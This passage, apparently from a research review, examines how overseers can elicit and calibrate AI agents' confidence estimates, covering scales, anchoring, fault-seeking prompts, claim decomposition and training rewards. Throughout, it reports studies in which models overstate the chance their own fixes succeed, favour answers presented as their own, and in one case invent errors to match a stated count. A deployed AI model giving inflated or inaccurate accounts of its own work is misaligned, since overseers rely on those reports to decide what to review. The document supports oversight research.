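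Most of the effect came from a small group of components in the middle and later layers. In Qwen, removing 3,000 of about 528,000 connections eliminated 75% to 79% of the signal. At least eight of the ten most important components were the same across different question sets, which suggests a general feature of the model more than a reaction to one subject. A check on Qwen2.5-7B found a similar group.

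This may help explain why the ranking is often still accurate. If a model first assesses its answer and later components then raise the stated number, the numbers would be too high but in roughly the right order. However, the evidence for the two steps comes from different models, all small by current standards, so this explanation is only a plausible guess for the systems that overseers actually use.

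Zhao and colleagues also weakened the inflation while the model was running. Shifting the activations of the top ten components reduced Qwen2.5-3B's ECE on one set of trivia questions from 0.492 to 0.111 and its Brier score from 0.430 to 0.130. In Llama-3.2-3B, replacing those activations with an average reduced the ECE from 0.570 to 0.018, but the Brier score was 0.161, worse than the 0.146 achieved by a milder intervention with an ECE of 0.063. The model's answers were equally often right in both cases, so the stronger intervention had removed some of its ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

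## How to ask: wording, scale, timing and anchors

Researchers with access to a model's weights can correct inflated confidence inside it, but an overseer who uses a commercial model can change only the question. Decision analysts have found that the form of a question affects the probabilities human experts give, sometimes greatly. The same is true of models, although some remedies that help people do little for models or make their answers worse.

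### The scale

Practised human forecasters benefit from a fine scale. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) found that rounding a large set of geopolitical forecasts to seven categories, about as many as phrases like "likely" can convey, made them less accurate.

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested how the scale affects the confidence that models report. They asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four open models about general knowledge, school mathematics and popular misconceptions, varying only the range of the confidence scale. On the usual 0–100 scale, each model's three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of its reports, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered exactly 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 chose 95 most often, and was right 85%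 of the time when it did. Answers also cluster on verbal scales. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), a model typically chose one of the top two categories on a verbal scale, and 98 or 99 on a scale from 0 to 99.

Dai and Wang compared scales using a measure from psychology called metacognitive efficiency. It starts with the share of right answers that got high confidence (above 90%, say) and the share of wrong answers that did. The inverse of the normal distribution converts each share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, and meta-d′ is the difference between the two. If 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones get high confidence, the converted values are 1.28 and −0.52, and meta-d′ is 1.8. If the shares are equal, meta-d′ is zero and the confidence carries no information. Dividing by d′, which measures how well the model tells right from wrong in the task itself,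 gives

metacognitive efficiency = meta-d′ / d′.

A value of 1 means the stated confidence reflects all the information the model used to answer, and a lower value means it reflects only some of that information.

A 0–20 scale gave the highest efficiency for all six models, and for a seventh that Dai and Wang added as a check. GPT-5.2 improved from 0.92 on the 0–100 scale to 0.95, and the others gained between 0.05 and 0.08. If the bell-curve assumption holds, these gains correspond to only 0.01 or 0.02 of AUROC. ECE fell by between 0.02 and 0.04. The size of the gain is uncertain because some accuracies in the study look too low. GPT-5.2 got only 78% of the school mathematics problems right, whereas GPT-4 got 93.6% right in the 2023 test by Xiong and colleagues, so some correct answers may have been marked wrong.

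The 0–20 scale loses little detail, because its 21 values correspond to the multiples of five on a 0–100 scale, which already made up between 89% and 97% of the models' reports. It may help because 18 and 19 are less habitual answers than 90 and 95. But its highest value below certainty is 19, or 95%, so in the billing example, where the threshold is 98%, only a fix rated 20 could pass. An overseer would then have to look up how often work rated 20 succeeds rather than take 20 to mean certainty, but a stated 98 needs the same check.

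Less familiar scales gave worse results. When the scale ran from 60 ("no confidence at all") to 100, GPT-5.2's efficiency fell to 0.69, because the models kept giving numbers near the top instead of using the whole range. Psychologists often use a similar scale, from 50% to 100%, when people choose between two answers. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested scales of 0–13 and 0–15 on four smaller models, using problems whose answers are exact probabilities. On a 0–100 scale, 31% of replies to problems stated in percentages included a number copied from the problem. The 0–13 and 0–15 scales nearly eliminated such matches but raised average error by 6.8 to 11.5 percentage points. Jhang did not test 0–20, which is much easier to convert to a percentage than 0–13.

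The exact wording seems to matter less than the scale. Telling GPT-5.2 to act as a calibrated forecaster made almost no difference in Dai and Wang's tests. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) compared ten methods of estimating confidence on 11 models, and most of the methods gave steady results when the researchers reworded the prompt.

### One number or several

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which Australian risk analysts developed for questions with little data, asks human experts for the lowest plausible probability of an event, then the highest, and then a best estimate. The aim is to make experts consider reasons for both a low and a high value before settling on one. For quantities, such as next year's number of infections, experts also state how likely their range is to contain the true value.

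*Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (Soll and Klayman, 2004) found that people's ranges were sometimes only 40% as wide as they needed to be. Asking separately for the low end and the high end reduced the problem. *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010) tested a four-question version on specialists in public health and ecology. Ranges that should have contained the true value 80% of the time did so 68% of the time, so the specialists were still overconfident, but less so than in earlier studies.

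This evidence is about the width of ranges, which the accept-or-review rule does not use. The expected loss from accepting a fix depends on the best estimate of its chance of success, not on whether the plausible range is 80% to 90% or 60% to 99%, so bounds are worth requesting only if they improve the best estimate.

Jhang's experiments are the closest available test on models, although Jhang asked for several estimates rather than bounds. In one, the same four smaller models solved two kinds of problem with exact answers. In the first kind, they had to update a probability on new evidence. In the second, they saw the same facts as either success rates or failure rates, so any difference between the two answers was an effect of framing. The table gives average errors in percentage points.

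| What the prompt asked for | Error, updating | Error, framing | Gap between framings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number | 5.05 | 7.89 | 9.22 |
| Step-by-step working, then one number | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Several estimates | 7.75 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 | 4.04 |

Asking for several estimates increased the error on updating problems and reduced it on framing problems. For weighted estimates, most of that reduction came from one model, Gemma 4 26B. Asking for weights made all three measures worse, by 2 to 4 points, because it led the models to write worse estimates. The weighting arithmetic had little effect, since replacing the weighted average with a plain average of the same estimates changed the errors by less than 0.1 points.

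Asking for several estimates instead of one posed less risk to stronger models, but it didn't clearly help them either. Jhang gave GPT-6.1 Sol a description of a keen birdwatcher named Tomasz and asked how likely it was that Tomasz drove long-haul trucks for a living and belonged to a birdwatching club. The model gave 2% when asked for one number, and values between 0.5% and 5% that averaged 1.9% when asked for five weighted estimates. Across 45 preregistered tests on five model configurations, only one effect clearly exceeded the minimum size Jhang had set in advance, and it was harmful. gpt-oss-120b should have given an outcome a probability of 100% after learning that it had happened, but asking for five estimates moved its answer about 10 points further from 100%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 improved by 4 points on the same test.

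In IDEA, the best estimate comes last. Jhang also varied whether models gave a single best estimate before listing the others, which made no detectable difference when averaged over the four smaller models. One likely reason for the contrast with people is that separate questions can prompt a person to recall different evidence, while a model writes all its estimates in one reply, where earlier estimates influence later ones.

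There is no evidence so far that the IDEA format helps models, and asking for weights is a mistake. The results support having the model reason before it gives the number. This advice is best supported for problems that the model can solve by working through them, as it did here. No calculation gives the chance that a software fix will work, though a model can break the question into parts.

### Whose answer the model rates

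Models tend to report more confidence in an answer when it is presented as their own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open models a question with a proposed answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The answer appeared either in the model's own turn of the conversation or in the user's message. Confidence in the same answer averaged 18 points higher when it appeared in the model's own turn. The difference ranged from under 2 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 points for Qwen3 30B. For GPT-5.2, it was 11 points. When the models chose from seven verbal levels instead of giving a percentage, the average difference grew to 27 points.

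The researchers recommend pasting the model's answer into the user's message before asking for confidence. This is easy to do and improved calibration in nearly every test. But in the main experiment they asked about all four options of each multiple-choice question, so three quarters of the answers were wrong, and anything that lowered confidence in every answer would have improved calibration. The effect also appeared on three sets of open questions, with average differences of 8 to 17 points.

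Lower confidence does not necessarily separate right answers from wrong ones any better. Kim and Kang had five open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, rate their confidence in answers without telling them who had written the answers. Correct answers were rated only 5.6 points higher than plausible wrong ones. The two ratings were the same in 46% of the pairs, and the wrong answer was rated higher in 22%. On a set of trivia questions, replacing a correct but nonstandard form of an answer with the standard form added 11.4 points, about twice the difference between right and wrong answers. The models may have been responding mainly to how familiar an answer looked.

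Xia and colleagues found that most of the methods they compared also struggled to distinguish answers with different meanings. They show by simulation why the usual scores can miss this weakness. An estimator that accurately reflects how hard each question is but ignores the answer can reach an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. It would help an overseer choose which of a hundred tasks to review, but not which of two proposed fixes for the same bug to accept.

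Using a different model as the rater doesn't reliably help. In a small test on 25 coding tasks, Kaddour and colleagues found that GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own fixes an average confidence of 74% and Gemini 3 Pro's fixes 51%. Gemini gave GPT's fixes 91% and its own 72%. Both models were overconfident about both sets. Kim and Kang therefore advise calibrating a separate rater on answers from the same source as the ones it will judge.

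They also advise testing confidence with the prompt the overseer will use, because their comparison of stated confidence with token scores gave different results with different prompts. A published result may therefore not hold for an overseer who uses a different prompt.

### Before, during or after the work

People are usually too optimistic about their own projects before they start. In a study of this planning fallacy, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) found that students expected to finish their theses in 34 days on average and took about 55. An agent's overseer can ask for an estimate before work begins, and again during the work and after it is complete.

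Kaddour and colleagues compared these times on their 100 software tasks, drawn at random from the benchmark SWE-bench Pro. The solutions change about four files on average. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks, and a separate agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. Before the work, this agent could read the code and its history but not run or change anything. During the work, it saw the record of the attempt at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it saw the finished fix and could explore the changed code. In one version of this last stage, the researchers asked the agent to check whether the fix was correct, and in another they asked it to find bugs before giving an estimate.

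The table gives the average estimate for each model, with the AUROC in brackets.

| Time and request | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| Afterwards, "is it correct?" | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
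| Afterwards, "find bugs" | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

Almost every estimate was far too high. In the standard review, Gemini's estimates were the furthest off, averaging a 77% chance of success for fixes that worked 22% of the time. Its estimates before starting the work averaged 99%, which left almost no room to distinguish easy tasks from hard ones.

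All three models separated successes from failures slightly better when asked before the work than in the standard review afterwards, even though they had more information by then. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking fix distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work, the agent gave a 45% chance of success and warned that the solution depended on an exact internal name it could not look up. After seeing a tidy but wrong fix, the reviewing agent gave an 82% chance.

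With only 100 tasks, though, the difference could be chance. For GPT, the 95% interval for AUROC was 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 afterwards. For Claude, it was 0.49 to 0.78 before and 0.42 to 0.67 afterwards. Each model's intervals overlap heavily and include 0.5, so the estimates may have been no better than guessing at either time. The difference went in the same direction in three models, which is suggestive but not a good reason to drop the later estimate. Early estimates have a separate advantage, which is that the overseer gets them before the model does the work.

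The models' confidence fell as they worked in 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's, by about the same amount whether the run eventually succeeded or failed. Claude's confidence fell slightly more on successful runs, by 46 points compared with 38 on failed ones. An overseer who tried to stop failing runs early by watching for a fall in confidence would also have stopped runs that were going to succeed.

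### Asking for faults

A well-known remedy for human overconfidence is to ask people why they might be wrong. In *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), people wrote down reasons for or against the answer they had chosen, and only the reasons against it improved calibration. Asking an agent to find bugs applies the same idea to code.

In tests by Kaddour and colleagues, asking the reviewer to look for problems lowered every model's average estimate by 12 to 15 points. Among failed fixes, the share rated at least 70% likely to work fell from 72% to 45%. One of these failed fixes was supposed to make a library catalogue return an additional book identifier. The standard reviewer saw a sensible one-line change and gave it an 85% chance of working. The reviewer told to look for problems traced the code further, noticed that a later step would still leave the identifier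 out, and gave it 25%. This deeper search raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

Lower estimates look better calibrated whenever success is rare, even if the reviewer has found nothing. To check for this, the researchers compared how far the estimates fell on fixes that worked and on fixes that failed. GPT's fell by 11 points on the fixes that worked and 12 on those that failed, and its AUROC did not improve. The request therefore only shifted GPT's estimates down, and recalibrating the standard estimates gave much better calibration for less money. On easy tasks, where most fixes work, the same shift could have made GPT underconfident.

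Claude's estimates fell by 8 points on working fixes and 16 on failed ones, and Gemini's fell by 5 and 18. A real search for faults should produce this larger drop on failed fixes, though the difference was not statistically significant for either model. The human remedy may therefore carry over to some models and not others. An overseer can test this by running both prompts on a few hundred tasks with known outcomes and comparing AUROC, which doesn't change when all estimates shift by the same amount.

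### Anchors

In 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment with a wheel of fortune that they had rigged to stop at 10 or 65. After each spin, people said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 for people who had seen 10, and 45 for people who had seen 65. The number acted as an anchor, pulling estimates towards it even though it was obviously irrelevant. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

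Researchers measure anchoring by dividing the difference between the two average or median estimates by the difference between the two anchors. Here the resulting index is 20/55, or 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and 1 means estimates moved as far as the anchor did. At an index of 0.4, changing a number in the prompt from 50% to 90% would raise a stated confidence by 16 points, which could easily change the decision from review to accept.

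Anchoring affects language models too. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, repeated the United Nations experiment and variations of it on six small, older models. The higher anchor usually raised their estimates, but by amounts that varied widely between models. In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o moved toward a numerical hint in 151 of 162 comparisons. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) puts the usual human anchoring index between 0.4 and 0.6 and reports that most models scored within or above that range. Larger models and reasoning models were less affected than the rest.

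More reasoning does not reliably reduce anchoring. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) varied how much models reasoned before answering and found no reduction at any level. Telling the models to restate every number in the prompt first reduced anchoring slightly on all five test questions, but the effect fell just short of statistical significance.

Some anchors contain real information, and a sensible estimator should use them. Jhang therefore gave models the same numbers labelled either as the output of a random-number generator or as figures from a reliable reference source. Each number was the true answer multiplied or divided by 1.5. When models were asked for a single estimate, Qwen3-8B had an index of about 0.95 for the random numbers, so it practically repeated them. The index was only 0.04 for gpt-oss-120b and also small for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Asking for several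 weighted estimates reduced Qwen's index to 0.34 but raised gpt-oss-120b's to 0.20. Responses to the "reliable" label varied by model.

The low figures for the best models probably understate the risk to an overseer. The questions were factual, and a model that knows the answer can ignore any anchor, but an agent can't look up whether its own fix will work. According to *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), Owusu and Feldman found that models with low confidence could be swayed by anchors even when they were accurate, while confidently wrong models could resist them. If that holds for agents, anchors will most influence the uncertain cases, where an overseer most needs an independent judgement.

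Numbers in a review prompt can also change what the model reports finding. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, asked six models to find language errors in 123 short passages and told them exactly how many to expect. Some prompts overstated the true number by two and others understated it by two. For the four GPT and Claude models, this four-error difference changed the number of errors reported by 3.3 to 3.7. When GPT-4o was told to expect six errors in a passage with four, it reported six, of which one was real and five were invented. The two Gemini models hardly responded to the stated number, but they missed many errors regardless of the prompt. Yang notes that the models may simply have been following instructions, since the prompt presented the number as fact. Even if so, a reviewer told to find three bugs is likely to report three.

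To avoid anchoring the agent's answer, an overseer should leave out of the prompt the expected number of faults, any earlier confidence estimate, another reviewer's verdict and the acceptance threshold. The agent's past success rate is relevant evidence, but if it appears in the prompt, the overseer can't tell how much it influenced the answer. Using it afterwards, in recalibration, lets the overseer give it a known weight.

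### A sample prompt

The prompt below is for reviewing a finished software fix. The overseer sends it to a fresh copy of the model, with the task description and the proposed change in the same message.

| Line of the prompt | Reason |
|---|---|
| "Below are a task description and a proposed change to the code." | The work appears as material from the user, which reduced overconfidence in the tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues. The line doesn't say who wrote it. |
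| "The change succeeds if it passes all of the project's acceptance tests." | The estimate needs a definite event, or nobody can later check it against the outcome. The definition should match what the overseer records as a success. |
| "Look for ways in which the change could fail, and describe any that you find. There may be none." | Looking for faults may improve discrimination for some models, as it seemed to for Claude and Gemini. The last sentence avoids suggesting a number of faults, in view of Yang's results. |
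| "Then estimate the chance that the change succeeds, as a whole number from 0 (certain to fail) to 20 (certain to succeed)." | Dai and Wang got the best results with this range. The labels make the number easy to convert to a probability. Asking for one estimate avoids the harm that Jhang found from asking for weights. |
| "Write only that number on the last line." | The model examines the work before it commits to a number, and software can read the result. In Dai and Wang's pilot tests, about 8% of replies contained a range or a decimal when the prompt did not ask for a whole number. |

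An overseer who can ask a second question should also ask the model for an estimate before it starts the work, using the same scale and definition of success. The later prompt should not include this earlier estimate.

Each line has some evidence or a practical reason behind it, but no study has tested them together. The line about faults is the most doubtful, since it doubled the cost of a review and gave GPT-5.2-Codex no benefit beyond what recalibration could provide. An overseer should keep the wording fixed once it is chosen, because a correction fitted to past answers may stop working when the scale, the request or the placement of the answer changes.

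## Splitting one confidence judgement into several

The sample prompt asks for one number for the whole fix. An overseer could instead ask for several, such as the chance that the fix removes the bug and the chance that it breaks nothing else, and then combine them. Decision analysts call this decomposition, and in 1968 Howard Raiffa, one of the founders of the field, called it the spirit of decision analysis. They use it because the parts of a question may be easier to judge than the whole. Few people could say how many packs of film a country buys in a year, but many could guess how many households own a camera and how many packs each one uses.

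### What happens when people split a judgement

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, argue that splitting an estimate into parts should help only if the whole is hard to estimate, the parts are easier, and the errors in the parts aren't all in the same direction. If two numbers are each 20% too high, for example, their product is 44% too high. MacGregor and Armstrong tested this with 280 people and ten quantities, which some people estimated directly and others by multiplying estimates of the parts.

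Splitting an estimate into parts usually helped a lot when the quantity was large and unfamiliar. Direct estimates of the number of car accidents in the United States each year were typically wrong by a factor of 93, and split estimates by a factor of less than 2. For smaller quantities, splitting mostly made estimates worse. The typical error for the yearly number of Argentine immigrants rose from a factor of 5 to 47. People disagreed about each part as much as about the total, so the parts were no easier to judge. An agent's chance of success isn't a huge, unfamiliar number, so splitting that judgement probably won't bring the largest gains, and the parts still need to be easier to judge than the whole for it to help.

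MacGregor and Armstrong also asked people how likely their estimates were to fall within 10% of the truth. Those who estimated directly said 38.9% on average, and 10.9% of their estimates were that close. Those who split the problem said 32.6%, and 9.0% were that close. Overconfidence was about 4 points lower among those who split the problem because they stated less confidence, even though they were right slightly less often.

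Splitting a judgement also depends on having a complete list of parts. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a diagram of the possible reasons a car won't start, and asked what share of failures each branch caused. According to Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, people who saw six named branches attributed 7.8% of failures to "all other problems". A second group saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and mischief. Their figure for "other" should have been 46.8% to cover the missing branches, but it was only 14.0%. Professional mechanics gave 21.5% when they should have given 44.1%. In a follow-up, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail at all, so a checklist with a missing item can make work look safer than it is.

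Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, found that much of this effect comes from availability, the tendency to judge causes by how easily they come to mind. Fischhoff and colleagues found the opposite effect when a list gave more detail, with a branch seeming more important when they showed it as two.

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explain such results by proposing that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. Each description has a level of support, s, which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than B is

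s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Suppose "the fix fails" has a support of 1 and "the fix works" has a support of 4. The judged chance of failure is 1/(1+4), or 20%. If listing three ways to fail raises the support for failure to 2, the judged chance becomes 2/(2+4), or 33%, although the code is the same. Listing reasons for success would lower the judged chance of failure. The effect is not universal. *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, by Idson, Krantz and colleagues, reports experiments in which the probabilities judged for the parts sometimes added up to more than the probability judged for the whole and sometimes to less.

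### The arithmetic of necessary conditions

If a task succeeds only when five independent conditions all hold, and each has a 95% chance of holding, the task has about a 77% chance of success (0.95⁵). With ten conditions, the chance falls to about 60%.

The conditions may not be independent. Imagine 100 tasks in which each of the five conditions fails five times. If all five fail on the same five tasks, 95 tasks succeed. If no two ever fail on the same task, 25 tasks fail and 75 succeed. In general, for conditions with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on,

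1 − (sum of all the 1 − pᵢ) ≤ P(all hold) ≤ smallest pᵢ,

and the lower limit is zero if the left-hand side is negative.

| Conditions, each at 0.95 | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.95 |

The figure that assumes independence is close to the bottom of the range. An agent that misreads a task will often fail several conditions at once, so the product of accurate estimates will usually be too low. Asking for each probability given that the earlier conditions hold would make the product exact, but those questions are harder to answer.

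Small errors in the parts also compound. If each of the five conditions really has a 90% chance but is stated at 95%, the stated figures multiply to 77% while the true chance of success is 59%, so a 5-point bias in each part becomes an 18-point bias in the whole. Underconfidence compounds in the same way. If each condition really has a 98% chance, the task succeeds 90% of the time, but the stated 95% figures still multiply to 77%. Rounding also matters at high thresholds, because five conditions at 99% multiply to 95.1%, well short of the 98% that the billing fix needs.

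Multiplying probabilities works only when all the conditions must hold. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, describe other cases that arise when engineers argue that a system is safe. If either of two independent safeguards is enough, and each works 90% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.1 × 0.1, or 99%. If two sets of tests both suggest that the same bug is gone, confidence should rise, but multiplying the two figures would lower it. Pooling several judges' estimates of one event requires yet another method. Herd and colleagues also call for a separate judgement of whether the parts, if true, would establish the whole. If the five conditions together have a 77% chance, and a task that meets them all succeeds 95% of the time, the chance of success falls to about 74%.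 The fault-tree results suggest that people would overestimate how often a task that meets all the conditions succeeds.

### Confidence Reasoning Graphs

*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a four-step method for agents. The method needs only the text record of one finished run, and no past outcomes.

1. A model starts from the claim that the agent completed its task and splits it into smaller claims, each of them necessary and all of them together sufficient. It can also restate a general claim for the task at hand. For a function that leaves the last number out of an average, "the reported bug has been resolved" becomes a claim that the corrected loop covers every position once. Splitting ends when the model can check each final claim, or leaf, on its own, and goes at most five levels deep.
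2. The same model searches the record for evidence about each leaf. It cites the steps involved and labels each item as supporting the claim, undermining it or leaving it unverified. An agent that gave up on running the tests, for example, leaves a claim unverified.
3. In a separate request for each leaf, a model sees the claim, its evidence and a shortened record, and states the probability that the claim is true.
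4. A program multiplies the leaf probabilities.

In one run, an agent had to enrol an employee in health insurance. The leaves for the main objective, such as creating the case and notifying the employee, each got between 93% and 96% confidence, but their combined confidence was 71%. Claims about data integrity and company policy lowered the overall figure to 58%, although the task had succeeded. In another successful run, the software rejected the agent's first attempt because of a forbidden status value. The agent corrected it, but the evidence step missed the correction, so the policy claim got 10% and the whole task 8%. A reviewer could quickly find and overrule that mistake because the tree shows which claim and step caused it.

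King and colleagues tested the method on 2,094 runs by GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3. The tasks were bug fixes from SWE-bench Verified, office workflows from EnterpriseOps-Gym and long, varied tasks from SkillsBench. Two other models, Qwen-3.8 27B and GPT-5.6 Sol, estimated the chance of success, either with a single question or with the full method.

| Tasks (success rate) | Estimator | ECE, one question | ECE, split | AUROC, one question | AUROC, split |
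|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes (73%) | Qwen | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Bug fixes (73%) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Office workflows (39%) | Qwen | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Office workflows (39%) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Long tasks (49%) | Qwen | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Long tasks (49%) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.65 |

Splitting improved calibration in every row, but simpler imitations of it did not. When Qwen was prompted to think in terms of a claim tree but give only one number, its ECE was 0.18, 0.46 and 0.38 on the three sets. Using the share of "true" verdicts among ten judgements of the whole task did no better. A score based on a second model's token probabilities had a respectable ECE of 0.10 on the bug fixes, but its AUROC was 0.47, because nearly every run received a value close to the average success rate.

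The full method with Qwen cost between $0.04 and $0.07 per run. The runs themselves cost $0.15 on average for office workflows and about $1 for the other two sets. On 609 further bug-fixing runs by coding agents, Qwen's ECE fell from 0.19 to 0.05 for Codex and to 0.11 for Claude Code.

### Whether splitting adds information

These calibration gains could arise without the split adding any information about individual tasks. A model that stated 95% for each of five leaves on every task would always arrive at 77%. On bug fixes with a 73% success rate it would look well calibrated, even though it gave the same estimate to fixes that worked and fixes that failed. Qwen's split estimates had Brier scores of 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 on the three sets, while stating each set's average success rate for every task would have scored 0.20, 0.24 and 0.25. An overseer with no past outcomes wouldn't know those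 rates, so matching them is a useful but modest gain.

King and colleagues' comparison of ways to combine the leaves is the best test of what multiplication does, because the trees and leaf estimates stay the same across methods. They ran it with Qwen on separate development tasks, which included office workflows and artificial bug fixes.

| Rule for combining leaves | ECE, office | AUROC, office | ECE, bug fixes | AUROC, bug fixes |
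|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Lowest leaf | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Lower limit | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.55 |
| Product | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.55 |

Multiplying the leaf estimates removes most of the overconfidence, while averaging them leaves it in place. But the average ranks the runs slightly better than the product does, so multiplying made the estimates more accurate overall without making them better at telling successes from failures. The leaf estimates for office workflows carried information, since their average doesn't depend on the number of leaves and still reached 0.71. The estimates for bug fixes carried very little.

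Another test, on development tasks, separates the effect of the tree from that of the leaf estimates. Asking Qwen for one number, with advice to think in claims, gave an AUROC of 0.73. Building the tree, showing it to Qwen and asking for one number gave 0.61, and the full method gave 0.68. On the main set of bug fixes, the drop from 0.66 to 0.57 was statistically significant. Splitting did little or nothing to improve Qwen's discrimination and sometimes harmed it.

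By contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol's AUROC rose on all three sets, and the rise from 0.50 to 0.67 on 975 office runs is too large to be chance. When it was asked a single question about each of these runs, its stated confidence averaged about 97%. Asking about each claim separately seems to have brought out doubts that its single answer did not show.

GPT's split estimates were too low, however. They averaged 15% on the office workflows, where 39% of runs succeeded. Qwen's averaged 39%, but its trees were less logical. King and colleagues had three models judge whether the parts in 300 trees added up to the whole. On the office workflows, the judges rated 42% to 64% of Qwen's smaller claims as necessary, compared with 65% to 80% of GPT's. On the bug fixes, Qwen's parts were sufficient for the whole in 67% to 82% of checks, compared with 92% to 99% for GPT's. Qwen's average was probably accurate partly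 because its errors cancelled out, with overconfident leaves raising the estimates and unnecessary claims lowering them. The method doesn't ensure that these errors will cancel out for another model or another kind of task.

Where past outcomes exist, recalibrating a single confidence judgement gives much of the same improvement as splitting it. King and colleagues tried temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of each stated confidence by a constant fitted on past results. It cut the ECE of Qwen's single answers from 0.49 to 0.16 on the office workflows and from 0.41 to 0.14 on the long tasks, but didn't help on the bug fixes. Temperature scaling can lower a stated 90% towards 50% but not below it, so it can't match a success rate of 39%. A correction without that limit would probably have closed most of the remaining gap.

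### When to split and when to stop

- Split when different evidence bears on different parts and each part is easier to judge than the whole. Jhang's models nearly eliminated their errors by working in steps, but on problems where they could calculate every step.
- Before adopting a split, compare its AUROC with that of a single question, as with the request to find bugs. If it is no higher, recalibrate the single number instead. With no known outcomes, the product is a better starting point than an untreated answer from an overconfident model.
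- Split doubts that call for different responses, and keep the numbers apart. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had agents rate their confidence in the next action and, separately, how incomplete the user's request was. A high second number made the agent ask the user a question. On simulated household tasks, half of them with details missing, this raised the F1 score for asking at the right times by 73% over a single confidence number. (F1 rewards asking when necessary and penalises needless questions.)
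- Stop when the same evidence would settle both halves of a claim. Two independent halves of a claim with a 95% chance should get about 97.5% each. If the model states 95% for both, the product drops to 90% and the overseer has learned nothing about the work.
- Allow for causes that the list leaves out, and take the figure from past work. If 4% of tasks failed even though every listed condition held, multiply the result by 0.96.
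- Check the limits before relying on the product. Five leaves at 96% have a lower limit of 0.80, so the work clears a threshold of 0.75 however the conditions depend on one another. If any leaf is below the threshold, the work needs a review. Both conclusions hold only if the leaf estimates are sound.
- Give the reviewer the lowest leaf along with the total. In the development tests it ranked runs at least as well as the product did, and it tells the reviewer where to look first.

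## Training a model to report its confidence truthfully

A developer can also train the model to report its confidence honestly, usually through reinforcement learning. Unlike better questions and careful splitting, this changes the model itself. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, a program gives each attempt a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. Whether the model learns to report its confidence honestly depends on how its stated confidence affects the reward.

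### Rewards that do not favour honesty

Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a chance p of being right, its expected reward is p whether the model states 70% confidence or 100%. This reward also favours guessing, because a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Published tests create the same incentive. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

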